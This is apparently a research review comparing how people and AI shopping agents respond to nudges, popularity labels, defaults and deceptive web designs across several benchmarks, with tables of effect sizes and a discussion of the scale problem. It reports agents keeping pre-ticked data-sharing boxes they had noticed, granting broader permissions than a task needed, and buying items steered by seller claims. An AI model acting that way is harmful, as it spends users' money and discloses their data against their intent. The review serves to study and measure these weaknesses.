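| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
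| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Among people, only the message had a statistically significant effect, and most of that seems to come from the Wirecutter endorsement.

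Cherep and colleagues average the four effects from the unmatched pairs and get about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. That average combines order and messages with ratings and prices, which a useful agent ought to consider. For messages alone, nine of the 17 models in the unmatched pairs had a smaller effect than people did. The human figure is imprecise, so these differences don't by themselves show that those nine models are harder to sway than people, or that the other eight, which had larger effects, amplify human susceptibility.

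### Messages as tie-breakers

A message moved o3's choices by 8 points when ratings and prices differed, by 19 when only prices differed, and by 48 when neither did. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. The comparison between the last two conditions is the cleanest because they use the same products and change only the prices.

Price likewise had a larger effect when ratings were equal. With Llama 4 Maverick, being cheaper raised a product's chances of being chosen by 30 points in the unmatched pairs and by 93 points once the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents apply simple rules in sequence: take the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings tie, or the one with the message if the prices tie too. Surprisingly, once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further barely raised its chances.

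Under Huang's formula for yes-or-no answers, the same push has a much larger effect on a chooser that is close to undecided. Another possible explanation, then, is that o3 gave the message the same weight throughout but had less to weigh against it when ratings and prices matched.

Not every model follows a strict sequence. Claude Sonnet 4's choices moved by 37 points even when it could have chosen by rating or price. In a smaller test with three products instead of two, ratings dominated six models' choices even more, with effects of 74 to 98 points, while messages added 5 to 25.

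Some models barely responded to messages, but for different reasons. Llama 4 Maverick responded to ratings and prices, and messages had little effect even when products were equal on both. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku also seem immune, but only because order affected their choices more than anything else. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it had viewed first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards the second. Ignoring a best-seller label is not much use in a shopping agent that also ignores most of the page.

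When ratings and prices were equal, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they had seen last. On listing pages, agents tend to favour products at the top. The tabs may explain the difference, because an agent that has just read the second page can add that product without going back, and the prompt included an instruction to avoid unnecessary actions. Cherep and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

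Averaged over models, the Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. In the unmatched pairs, the two-for-one offer raised a product's chances by 42 points for consumables such as cheese and chocolate, and by 37 points for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras. A second mirror is worth much less to most households than a second cheese, so the agents may have been responding to the phrase as well as to the value of the offer.

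### A game with a right answer

ABxLab can't show whether a message led an agent to a worse product, because nobody knows which of two pairs of headphones is best. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group gave eight models a game that psychologists had designed for people, in which every choice has a known value (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*).

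The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize, and the player knows what each prize is worth but not how many there are. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs pays

8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points.

The player can uncover any of the hidden numbers, usually for 2 points each, so playing well means knowing when to stop. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

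In one version, the game offers a default basket before the player has uncovered anything. The default is always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of what they are worth. Without the offer, people ended up with that basket in 51% of games. With the offer, people ended up with it in 88% of games and the models in 89% to 100%.

Cherep and colleagues use "hypersensitive" to mean more sensitive than people, who are already sensitive. The default was good advice, so being hypersensitive to it didn't have to mean losing points. The default raised people's earnings from 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned just under 180. The models' lead over people could be due to chance, but they did no worse.

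Suggestions were more harmful. The game picked a basket at random and showed a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" The message is useful, but it gives only the largest prize count in one basket. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. In these games, people earned 172 points and no model earned more than 159. GPT-4o had matched people's earnings in games without a suggestion, so the suggestion probably made its choices worse.

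Results varied more when the suggestion came after the player had already picked a basket. People switched to the suggested basket 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, sometimes to a basket worse than the one they had, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time. The models were still sensitive to the nudges when asked to think step by step or shown games that people had played.

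All eight models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction between following a cue often and being worse off for following it still applies.

### A grocery shop, first for people and then for agents

The best human comparison for defaults and popularity labels comes from a German experiment in *Who can be nudged* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021). The experiment asked 1,561 people to imagine that they were cooking for friends and still needed tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. An online shop offered two products of each kind, which had been about equally popular in a pretest.

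For some participants, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. For others, a label described one product as having the highest customer recommendation rate. A third group saw both cues on the same product. Half of each group saw the cues on one set of products and half on the other, so that real preferences would cancel out. If the cues had no effect, participants should pick the product with the cue 50% of the time.

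In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this shop in English and sent 3,600 agents through it. The agents ran on six models and navigated the shop with Browser Use, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. Each agent bought six products, for a total of 21,600 choices. A control group saw no cues and picked the target about half the time, as expected.

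The percentages below are estimates for a typical participant or agent. The human estimates are calculated from the published log-odds because Ingendahl and colleagues show the raw percentages only in charts.

| Chooser | Took the preselected product | Took the labelled product |
|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 62% | 58% |
| People, second experiment | 61% | 62% |
| Agents, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
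| Agents, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |

Both cues move people and agents in the same direction, but they move agents much more. Each cue raised the share of people choosing the cued option by about 8 to 12 percentage points, and both together raised it to only about 70%. Either cue alone raised the share for agents by 36 to 48 points.

The comparison is close but not perfect. Halimeh and colleagues translated the shop and changed the label from recommendation to satisfaction, and the people were paid panel members making imaginary purchases. People also have their own tastes, so someone who likes dark bread has a reason to reject a preselected white loaf. Each agent had only an instruction to select its "preferred product" and no information about what the user or the guests liked to eat, so even a weak cue could settle the choice.

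### What more reasoning changes

In the pooled results, high reasoning weakened the effect of the default and strengthened the effect of the label. Halimeh and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. They argue that a default works when the chooser doesn't stop to think, while a label works only if the chooser takes in its meaning. If so, more reasoning would change which cues sway an agent but wouldn't protect it from all of them.

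Individual models' results support the first half of this pattern better than the second. The two Gemini figures for labels in this table follow from the published estimates.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Label, no reasoning | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
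| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | almost 100% |

Reasoning clearly weakened the default's effect in three of the six models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, it eliminated the effect. Reasoning clearly strengthened the label's effect in only two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and very slightly weakened it in GPT-5.4. Several models could hardly choose the labelled product more often, since they already chose it nearly every time without reasoning. It is safer to conclude that reasoning failed to reduce the label's effect than that it generally increases it.

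Switching reasoning off also affects models differently. Halimeh and colleagues checked this by asking the six models to count letters in words such as "waspbewwy", which is hard to do without spelling the word out. With reasoning off, the two OpenAI models spelled out the word in at most 5% of their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 87% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all of them, and both counted perfectly. If the Claude models also reason in their visible answers while shopping, the experiment hardly changed how much they reasoned, and the small differences for Claude are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

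The human experiments give the dual-process explanation little support. In their second experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues told half the participants that they would have to justify their choices in writing to an expert committee. These participants spent longer in the shop (an average of 181 seconds, against 148 for the others) and wrote roughly twice as much about their choices, but both cues influenced them just as much. People who enjoy thinking hard were slightly less likely to keep the default in the first experiment, but that result didn't recur in the larger second experiment.

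One possible reason is that people keep a default both to save effort and because they read it as the shop's recommendation. Someone who thinks harder could give that recommendation more weight.

### Agents that choose without writing anything

Decision models such as Jev are a useful contrast because they produce no text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, November 2026) tested three of them, running each through the grocery shop 600 times. The same team was behind the agent version of the shop.

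| Decision model | No cue | Preselected product | Labelled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 47–49% | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 47–49% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 47–49% | 97.5% | 75% |

All three responded more strongly to the default than to the label. The agents built on language models responded more strongly to the label on average, even with reasoning off. This fits the idea that defaults most influence choosers that don't deliberate. But Kaltenpoth and colleagues caution that the task text and software differed slightly between the two studies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

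Two features of the set-up may also have raised these figures. First, the software always carried out the model's most probable action, so a model that gave 55% to one action and 45% to another would take the first every time. Second, a preselected product needs no click, so a model that gave the highest probability to "go to the next tab" would keep the default without comparing the two loaves.

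A decision model completed a shopping trip in about six seconds for about a tenth of a cent, 60 to 280 times less than the language models cost. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use decision models for routine choices, such as accepting whatever a page has already filled in. On this evidence, those are the choices where a default would sway decision models most.

### Is it a mistake to trust the label?

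The agents took the labelled product 98% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were more gullible. If two loaves seem equally good and customers are more satisfied with one of them, that is a reason to buy it. As with the badges in ACES, the agents had no way of knowing that the labels were arbitrary.

Suppose that labels of this kind are only slightly informative, and the labelled product is the better one for the user in 55% of cases. An agent that always follows the label then makes the right choice 55% of the time. A chooser that follows it 62% of the time, as people did in the second grocery experiment, is right in

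0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.45 ≈ 51%

of cases, assuming that it has nothing else to go on. When a label is the only useful difference between two products, the best policy is to follow it every time, however weak the evidence. (People's lower figure may still have been sensible for them, because they had tastes to satisfy.) A rate near 100% therefore can't tell us whether an agent treats the label as a faint hint or as proof.

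This suggests that reasoning may help agents judge which cues deserve weight. A preselected loaf with no explanation may be the shop's most profitable one, while a satisfaction label at least claims to be about quality, so a careful agent should give the label more weight than the default. Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning ignored the default and took nearly every labelled product, which could be better judgement. The experiment can't decide between this more favourable reading and the one that Halimeh and colleagues prefer, because both predict the same choices.

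To test whether an agent uses a label as evidence, researchers could give it a reason to reject the label. The labelled loaf could cost more or have a worse rating, or the page could disclose that the shop sells the label to its suppliers. An agent that uses the label as evidence should switch to another loaf once the reason is strong enough, and the point at which it switches would show how much weight it gives the label. ABxLab is a partial test of this. When the ratings differed, o3 mostly went by the rating, but messages still had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Errors are clearer in the basket game, where some models gave up a better basket for a worse one after a suggestion.

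An agent's trust in a claim should also depend on who makes it. A shop can print "highest customer satisfaction" on anything, and it has more reason to do so if agents almost always follow such labels. An agent with a browser could check whether Wirecutter recommends a product, but it can't check a satisfaction label that has no survey or numbers to support it.

Keeping the default was probably harmless in the grocery shop too, since people had rated the two products in each pair about equally. It would matter more on the hotel page, where leaving the box ticked costs the traveller $15 for a breakfast they may not want. We can't tell from the grocery experiments whether an agent would untick the box, because every agent had to buy one product from each pair and couldn't decline both.

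## Are agents misled by deceptive interfaces more often than people?

The evidence conflicts. In one large comparison, agents and people fell for deceptive designs about equally often. In another, agents fell for them roughly twice as often as people. In both studies, quiet tricks such as pre-ticked extras misled most agents and more than half of people. The results differ mainly for pressure and popularity claims.

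A deceptive design works against what the user intended, whereas a nudge can serve the user, so mistakes are easier to identify here than they were in the grocery shop. For example, if a traveller asked only for a room, paying for breakfast as well is clearly a mistake.

### How well deceptive designs work on people

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told American consumers that they had automatically joined an identity-theft protection plan, and varied what they had to do to get out of it. Slides published by CPPA (2022), California's privacy regulator, show that 11% accepted the plan in the control group, 26% with a mild deceptive design and 42% with an aggressive one. Counting people who quit the experiment partway as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

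Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and that price mattered little by comparison. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) similarly found that hiding the consent options behind an extra click affected people's choices more than changing only how the options looked.

### Nine kinds of trick on live websites

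*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 people and five agents on 55 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Starbucks. A browser extension added deceptive designs to the pages, and each of the 313 tasks led the user to one of them. The additions were convincing enough that 25 of the 29 people thought they came from the websites.

The table shows how often people and agents avoided each kind of design. The first three agents used Browser Use, which gave the model both screenshots and HTML. The last two received only screenshots.

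| Design | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's agent (GPT-4o) | Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading visual emphasis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Fake social proof | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 83% | 97% |
| Forced action | 92% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 85% | 83% |
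| Pop-up ad | 86% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 66% | 66% |
| Disguised ad | 60% | 69% | 45% | 47% | 84% | 84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43% | 51% | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Preselection | 44% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 24% | 19% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 9% | 8% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| All designs | 67.5% | 68.3% | 63.8% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

People and agents thus had trouble with the same designs. Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between them overall, or between any two of them on any single kind of design. But each agent encountered each kind only about 35 times, so this doesn't show that they are equally good at avoiding deception. All five agents did worse than people on preselection and hidden information, by up to 31 percentage points. The preselection result fits the grocery-shop result, where agents kept the default far more often than people did.

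The people in this study may also have been unusually good at avoiding tricks. Their median age was 25, and all of them shopped online at least once a week. Several said they dismiss pop-ups by reflex. This habit doesn't help with a pre-ticked box, which the user has to notice and untick.

The results also depended heavily on how the agent read the page. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93% of pop-up ads with Browser Use and 66% from screenshots alone, probably because the HTML revealed close buttons that were hard to see. It did better on disguised ads from screenshots alone (84%) than with Browser Use (47%). In some of these cases, Browser Use had marked the fake button as clickable but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

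### Does it help to have a person watching?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with a different deceptive design. They tested six agents: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Browser Use, plus OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent. Twenty-two people then did the tasks on eight of the sites alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause or stop.

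As in SusBench, people and agents both struggled with bad defaults, trick questions and hidden information, and mostly resisted urgency and shaming. But they failed for different reasons. People skimmed the page or followed habits. Some created an account they didn't need because they were used to websites requiring one.

Agents sometimes noticed a deceptive design and went along with it anyway. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both saw that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in its basket and still went to the checkout, whereas 70% of people working alone avoided that trick. Agents also avoided many designs without recognising them as manipulative, for example by taking the first item with a reasonable price. On another page, the same shortcut could lead them to the product the seller is promoting.

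Supervision raised the avoidance rate for 10 of the 16 designs, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. These are the five designs that supervised people avoided least:

| Design | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

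Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so small differences mean little. When Operator was tested without a supervisor, it stopped to ask for confirmation on these same five designs and avoided the other 11 designs by itself. Asking for confirmation therefore protects users only if they decide better than the agent would have, and here they often approved the choice the page was designed to promote.

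Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants focused on the option the agent chose and overlooked others. They reported not noticing a deceptive design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent acted as it did. Part of the improvement came from stopping tasks when something looked odd, which avoids the trick but leaves the user without the booking or purchase.

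### A study in which agents did much worse

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a much larger gap. The study used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real pages. Each agent tried every task ten times. The 200 human participants, who were not warned about deceptive designs, completed 1,600 tasks in total.

| Chooser | Fell for the design, generated sites | Fell for the design, real pages |
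|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

The agents could do the tasks. They succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on versions of the generated sites without the deceptive designs.

People did about as well here as in SusBench, where they fell for 32.5% of the designs, but the agents did worse. GPT-5 fell for 32% of the designs in SusBench and about 70% here. Artificial websites can't be the main reason, because the gap is nearly as large on the copies of real pages.

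### Why the studies disagree

Comparing similar categories shows where the DECEPTICON and SusBench results diverge. DECEPTICON's "sneaking" category includes both pre-ticked extras and hidden fees, so it only roughly matches SusBench's preselection. The percentages are how often each group fell for the design. The DECEPTICON figures come from the generated sites.

| Design | SusBench, people | SusBench, agents | DECEPTICON, people | DECEPTICON, agents |
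|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection or sneaking | 56% | 63–87% | 55% | 50–86% |
| Forced action | 8% | 8–17% | 34% | 46–72% |
| Social proof | 9% | 6–7% | 18% | 60–94% |

SusBench and DECEPTICON report nearly the same results for sneaky extras but almost opposite results for social proof, probably because the social proof promotes different things. In SusBench's example, it promotes a free trial unrelated to the task, and the agent can click "No, thanks." DECEPTICON's social proof includes questionable reviews and claims about how many people are viewing an item, which can bear directly on the choice the user has asked the agent to make. Experiments with ordinary popularity labels suggest that agents are especially easy to sway in that situation.

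How agents compare with people overall therefore depends partly on which deceptive designs a benchmark includes. People and agents both avoid four of SusBench's nine kinds at least 83% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference. DECEPTICON includes obstruction, a category SusBench lacks, which worked on agents 86% to 100% of the time and on people 44% of the time.

The results also depend on how a study scores agents' choices. One agent in DECEPTICON chose between two air fryers that both cost $882.90, and picked the one with a claimed discount from $1,669.99. Cuvin and colleagues count this as falling for the design. But if the two are otherwise equal, an agent that ignored the claim would still pick that air fryer about half the time. The claim influenced this agent's reasoning, but it isn't clear that the user lost anything.

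The studies also treat requests for confirmation differently. Tang and colleagues recorded cases where an agent stopped to ask the user separately. In SusBench, when OpenAI's agent asked for permission, another model automatically answered yes. Asking the user could therefore count as a safeguard in one study and lead to a failure in the other.

Failed tasks can also make agents seem less susceptible than they are, because an agent that gets stuck on the search page never reaches the ticked box at the checkout. Cuvin and colleagues tested the OpenAI and Anthropic computer-use agents on 60 tasks. The agents fell for the deceptive design in 42% and 47% of tasks, respectively, and failed 38% and 28%. If those failures don't overlap with the cases where the design worked, excluding them raises the figures to about 68% and 64%. Guo and colleagues did exclude cases where an agent never responded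 to the design.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, avoid this problem by reporting all four possible outcomes. Here are two of their six agents, both running on GPT-4o:

| Agent | Fell for it, finished | Fell for it, failed | Avoided it, finished | Avoided it, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
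| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |

Browser Use fell for the deceptive design more than four times as often as WebArena, but WebArena mostly avoided it by failing the task. The two agents were almost equally likely to finish the task without falling for the design, which is what the user wanted.

### Are more capable agents easier to deceive?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of tasks in which the deceptive design worked rose from 43.8% for the smallest model (38.5% in the paper's text) to 73.7% for the largest. But the share of tasks completed successfully rose proportionally more, from 11.7% to 38.6%. The smallest model neither succeeded nor fell for the design in at least 44% of tasks, so much of its apparent resistance may have been incompetence.

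The evidence on reasoning is harder to dismiss:

| Reasoning limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task succeeded | Fell for the design |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% |

Fewer failures could explain the rise between the first two rows, but not between the last two, where success fell. In one task, Gemini closed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer at both the lowest and highest reasoning limits. At the lowest, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing, but at the highest it later remembered the pop-up, decided that it might be a clue to quality and bought that air fryer. More reasoning made little difference for o3.

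Newer models show the opposite trend in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated marketplaces favour some products through sponsored places, fees that appear late, scarcity messages and other common sales practices. All the facts shown are true, so *CAVEAT* tests commercial steering more than outright deception. An agent scores only if it buys the one product in each task that is best for the user, so an agent that gets stuck doesn't score.

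With all the practices active in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning and 90.0% at high reasoning. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought it at low reasoning. But more reasoning didn't always help. In a shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning found the best one in 90% of runs without the steering. With the steering, it found the best one in none of 50 runs, and each time it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. There were no human participants, so we don't know how many people would have looked further.

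A recent model can also finish every task and still accept something the user doesn't need. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on screens that asked for access to things such as photos, files or location. When the screen highlighted and preselected broader access than the task required, GPT-6 Luna completed every task, so a test of completion alone would have given it a perfect score, but it chose the minimum necessary permission in only 40% of tasks.

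## Does a bigger shift in choices prove that agents amplify the human effect?

A bigger shift in choices doesn't prove that agents amplify the human effect. A badge can shift an agent's choices more than people's because the agent gives the badge more weight, or because it acts more consistently on the same weight, and the size of the shift in percentage points doesn't distinguish the two.

Cherep and colleagues write that agents in ABxLab often amplified human susceptibility three- to tenfold or more. The highest multiples come from order and ratings, where the human effects were too small to distinguish from zero. For messages, the comparison with people covers only the unmatched pairs. The largest shift in any model on those pairs was 37 points, less than four times the human shift of 10.

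### One badge, two choosers

Suppose the Harbour and the Station are equally good and cost the same, but the Station has a "best seller" badge. In a logit model, the probability of booking the Station is

P(Station) = σ(c × v),

where v is how much better the Station seems, c is how consistently the chooser acts on that difference, and σ is the logistic function. When c is close to zero, the choice is nearly a coin toss. When c is large, the chooser almost always takes whichever hotel seems better, even if the difference is small. (In Huang's formula for yes-or-no answers, s plays the opposite role, so c corresponds to 1/s.)

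Suppose the badge adds 0.5 units of value and each extra dollar of price subtracts 0.25. The badge is then worth 0.5/0.25 = $2. The table shows how often two choosers who both have these values book the Station.

| Consistency | No badge | Badge | Badge, but $2 dearer | Badge, but $3 dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 50% | 98% | 50% | 12% |

The badge moves the less consistent chooser by 10 points and the more consistent one by 48, almost five times as much. But a $2 surcharge cancels the badge's effect on both, because both weigh the badge equally against money. At a $3 surcharge, the more consistent chooser is far better at avoiding the overpriced hotel, even though it had seemed more suggestible.

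An experimenter who sees only the choices can't separate c from v, because a fitted model estimates only their product. The badge's estimated weight is therefore 0.4 for one chooser and 4 for the other, and a dollar's is 0.2 and 2, but the ratio of the badge's weight to the dollar's is 2 for both. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports its results on language models as ratios for this reason.

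Researchers on consumer choice call this the scale problem. Swait and Louviere (1993) showed how to test whether two groups have different preferences or only different levels of consistency. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns marketers that two markets can appear to differ in price sensitivity when buyers in one are only less decisive. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) explain that some researchers attribute much of the apparent variation between consumers to differences in consistency.

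### Are models more consistent than people?

Some are. Ge and colleagues fitted the same model of risky choice to people and language models. Here are some of their estimates for gambles with stated odds:

| Chooser | Attitude to risk (1 = neutral) | Decisiveness with gains |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 832 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 815 |
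| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 221 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 27 |

On these figures, the three reasoning models have nearly the same risk preferences as people but are eight to ten times as decisive. Gemini 2.5 Flash is less decisive than people, so not all language models are more decisive than people.

However, a second version of the model fits about as well with a risk parameter for people of 0.04 instead of 0.87. A value of 0.04 means that people are extremely cautious, and in this version the difference between people and AI models comes from their tastes. This is the scale problem again, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted numbers as precise.

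In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and estimated how much weight each model put on price and review scores. Models that chose more consistently tended to have larger weights on both. Dividing the review weight by the price weight removes the effect of consistency and gives the dollar value of an extra review point. At a room rate of $250, an extra point on the ten-point scale was worth $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Across models, this dollar value had almost no correlation with consistency.

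Kireyev also compares these values with published estimates for people, which range from zero to about $61 per point. The models' values range from $68 to $1,071, which suggests that the models give reviews more weight relative to price than people do. But nobody has given people the same hotel choices, and most of the human estimates come from market data. The models' values also depend on the prompt. For example, Phi-4 Mini's value fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason before answering.

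*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally valued room features more highly than guests did in an earlier study. Describing the user as a student on a budget lowered the models' valuations. Reviews and views are real information about a hotel, so neither study is about presentation effects, but the same method would work for a badge.

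### What the ratios in ABxLab suggest

ABxLab measured the effects of messages, prices and ratings on the same choices, so it allows a rough version of this calculation. These are the effects in percentage points for the unmatched pairs, with the message effect divided by each of the others:

| Chooser | Message | Cheaper | Higher rated | Message ÷ cheaper | Message ÷ higher rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
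| People | 9.9 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 1.05 | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 32.5 | 46.7 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.8 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 21.2 | 43.1 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 24.5 | 61.8 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4's message effect is nearly four times the human one, and its price effect is larger than the human one by about the same factor. Relative to price, it seems to weigh messages about as much as people do, and GPT-5 seems to weigh them only half as much. Relative to ratings, all four models seem to weigh messages less than people do. If these ratios were reliable, the large raw shifts would mostly reflect the models' more consistent choices.

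These ratios aren't reliable, mainly because the human effects of price and rating aren't statistically significant. If the true human price effect were 3 points, the human ratio of message effect to price effect would be 3.3, and messages would influence every model in the table less, relative to price, than they influence people. If the price effect were 20 points, the ratio would be 0.5, and the comparison would reverse for every model.

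Percentage points also measure value unevenly, because each added dollar shifts a choice by fewer points as the choice approaches certainty. A $4 discount would move the less consistent chooser from the hotel example by 19 points and the more consistent one by 50, the largest shift possible from an even split. Dividing the effect of the $2 badge by the discount's gives 0.52 for the less consistent chooser and 0.96 for the more consistent one, although the true ratio is 0.5 for both. A ratio of percentage-point shifts can therefore suggest amplification where there is none.

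Cherep and colleagues also fitted a logit model, and its percentage-point effects correlated at about 0.93 with the original ones. This is a useful check on the statistics, but it doesn't remove the scale problem, because both sets of effects depend on how consistently an agent chooses as well as how much weight it gives to presentation.

The ratios also change with the products on offer. When ratings were equal, the ratio of message to price rose from 1.14 to 2.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell from 0.55 to 0.29 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues suspect that agents apply simple rules in sequence. If so, an agent may not trade off a message against price at a fixed rate.

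### A crowd of people and a thousand runs of one model

The combined choices of a group of perfectly consistent people can look like those of one inconsistent chooser. Suppose every traveller values the badge at $2 and always books the hotel they like better. Their tastes are spread evenly, from those who would pay $10 extra for the Harbour to those who would pay $10 extra for the Station. The badge changes the bookings only of travellers who preferred the Harbour by less than $2. They are one traveller in ten, so the Station's share rises from 50% to 60%, as it did for the single chooser with a consistency of 0.8.

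If a badge attracts some people and puts others off, their responses also partly cancel out. Ge and colleagues pooled their 360 participants, so the low human figure for decisiveness may partly reflect disagreement among people rather than individual indecision.

Repeated runs of one model vary much less than answers from different people. Reusens and colleagues treat the runs as draws from a single decision-maker, so a thousand runs provide more information about that decision-maker but don't represent a thousand shoppers. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found almost no variation between simulated participants in any of its groups of language models. Increasing the randomness of a model's output doesn't necessarily make its answers vary more. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the same rating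 in every trial of one condition at a randomness setting that researchers often expect to produce human-like variety.

This uniformity particularly distorts Cohen's d. If every answer is identical, calculating d means dividing by zero, a problem that *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) notes in earlier work. If the answers are nearly identical, d can be very large. This may partly explain why language models often produce larger effect sizes than people in repeated psychology experiments, a pattern that *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes.

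ABxLab's human data has other weaknesses. Its 1,500 choices came from only 30 people, and one person's 50 choices are not independent of each other. ABxLab also has no human results for the pairs with equal ratings or prices, where messages moved some models' choices by more than 50 points. People might respond more strongly to messages there too, since they would have less other information to base a choice on.

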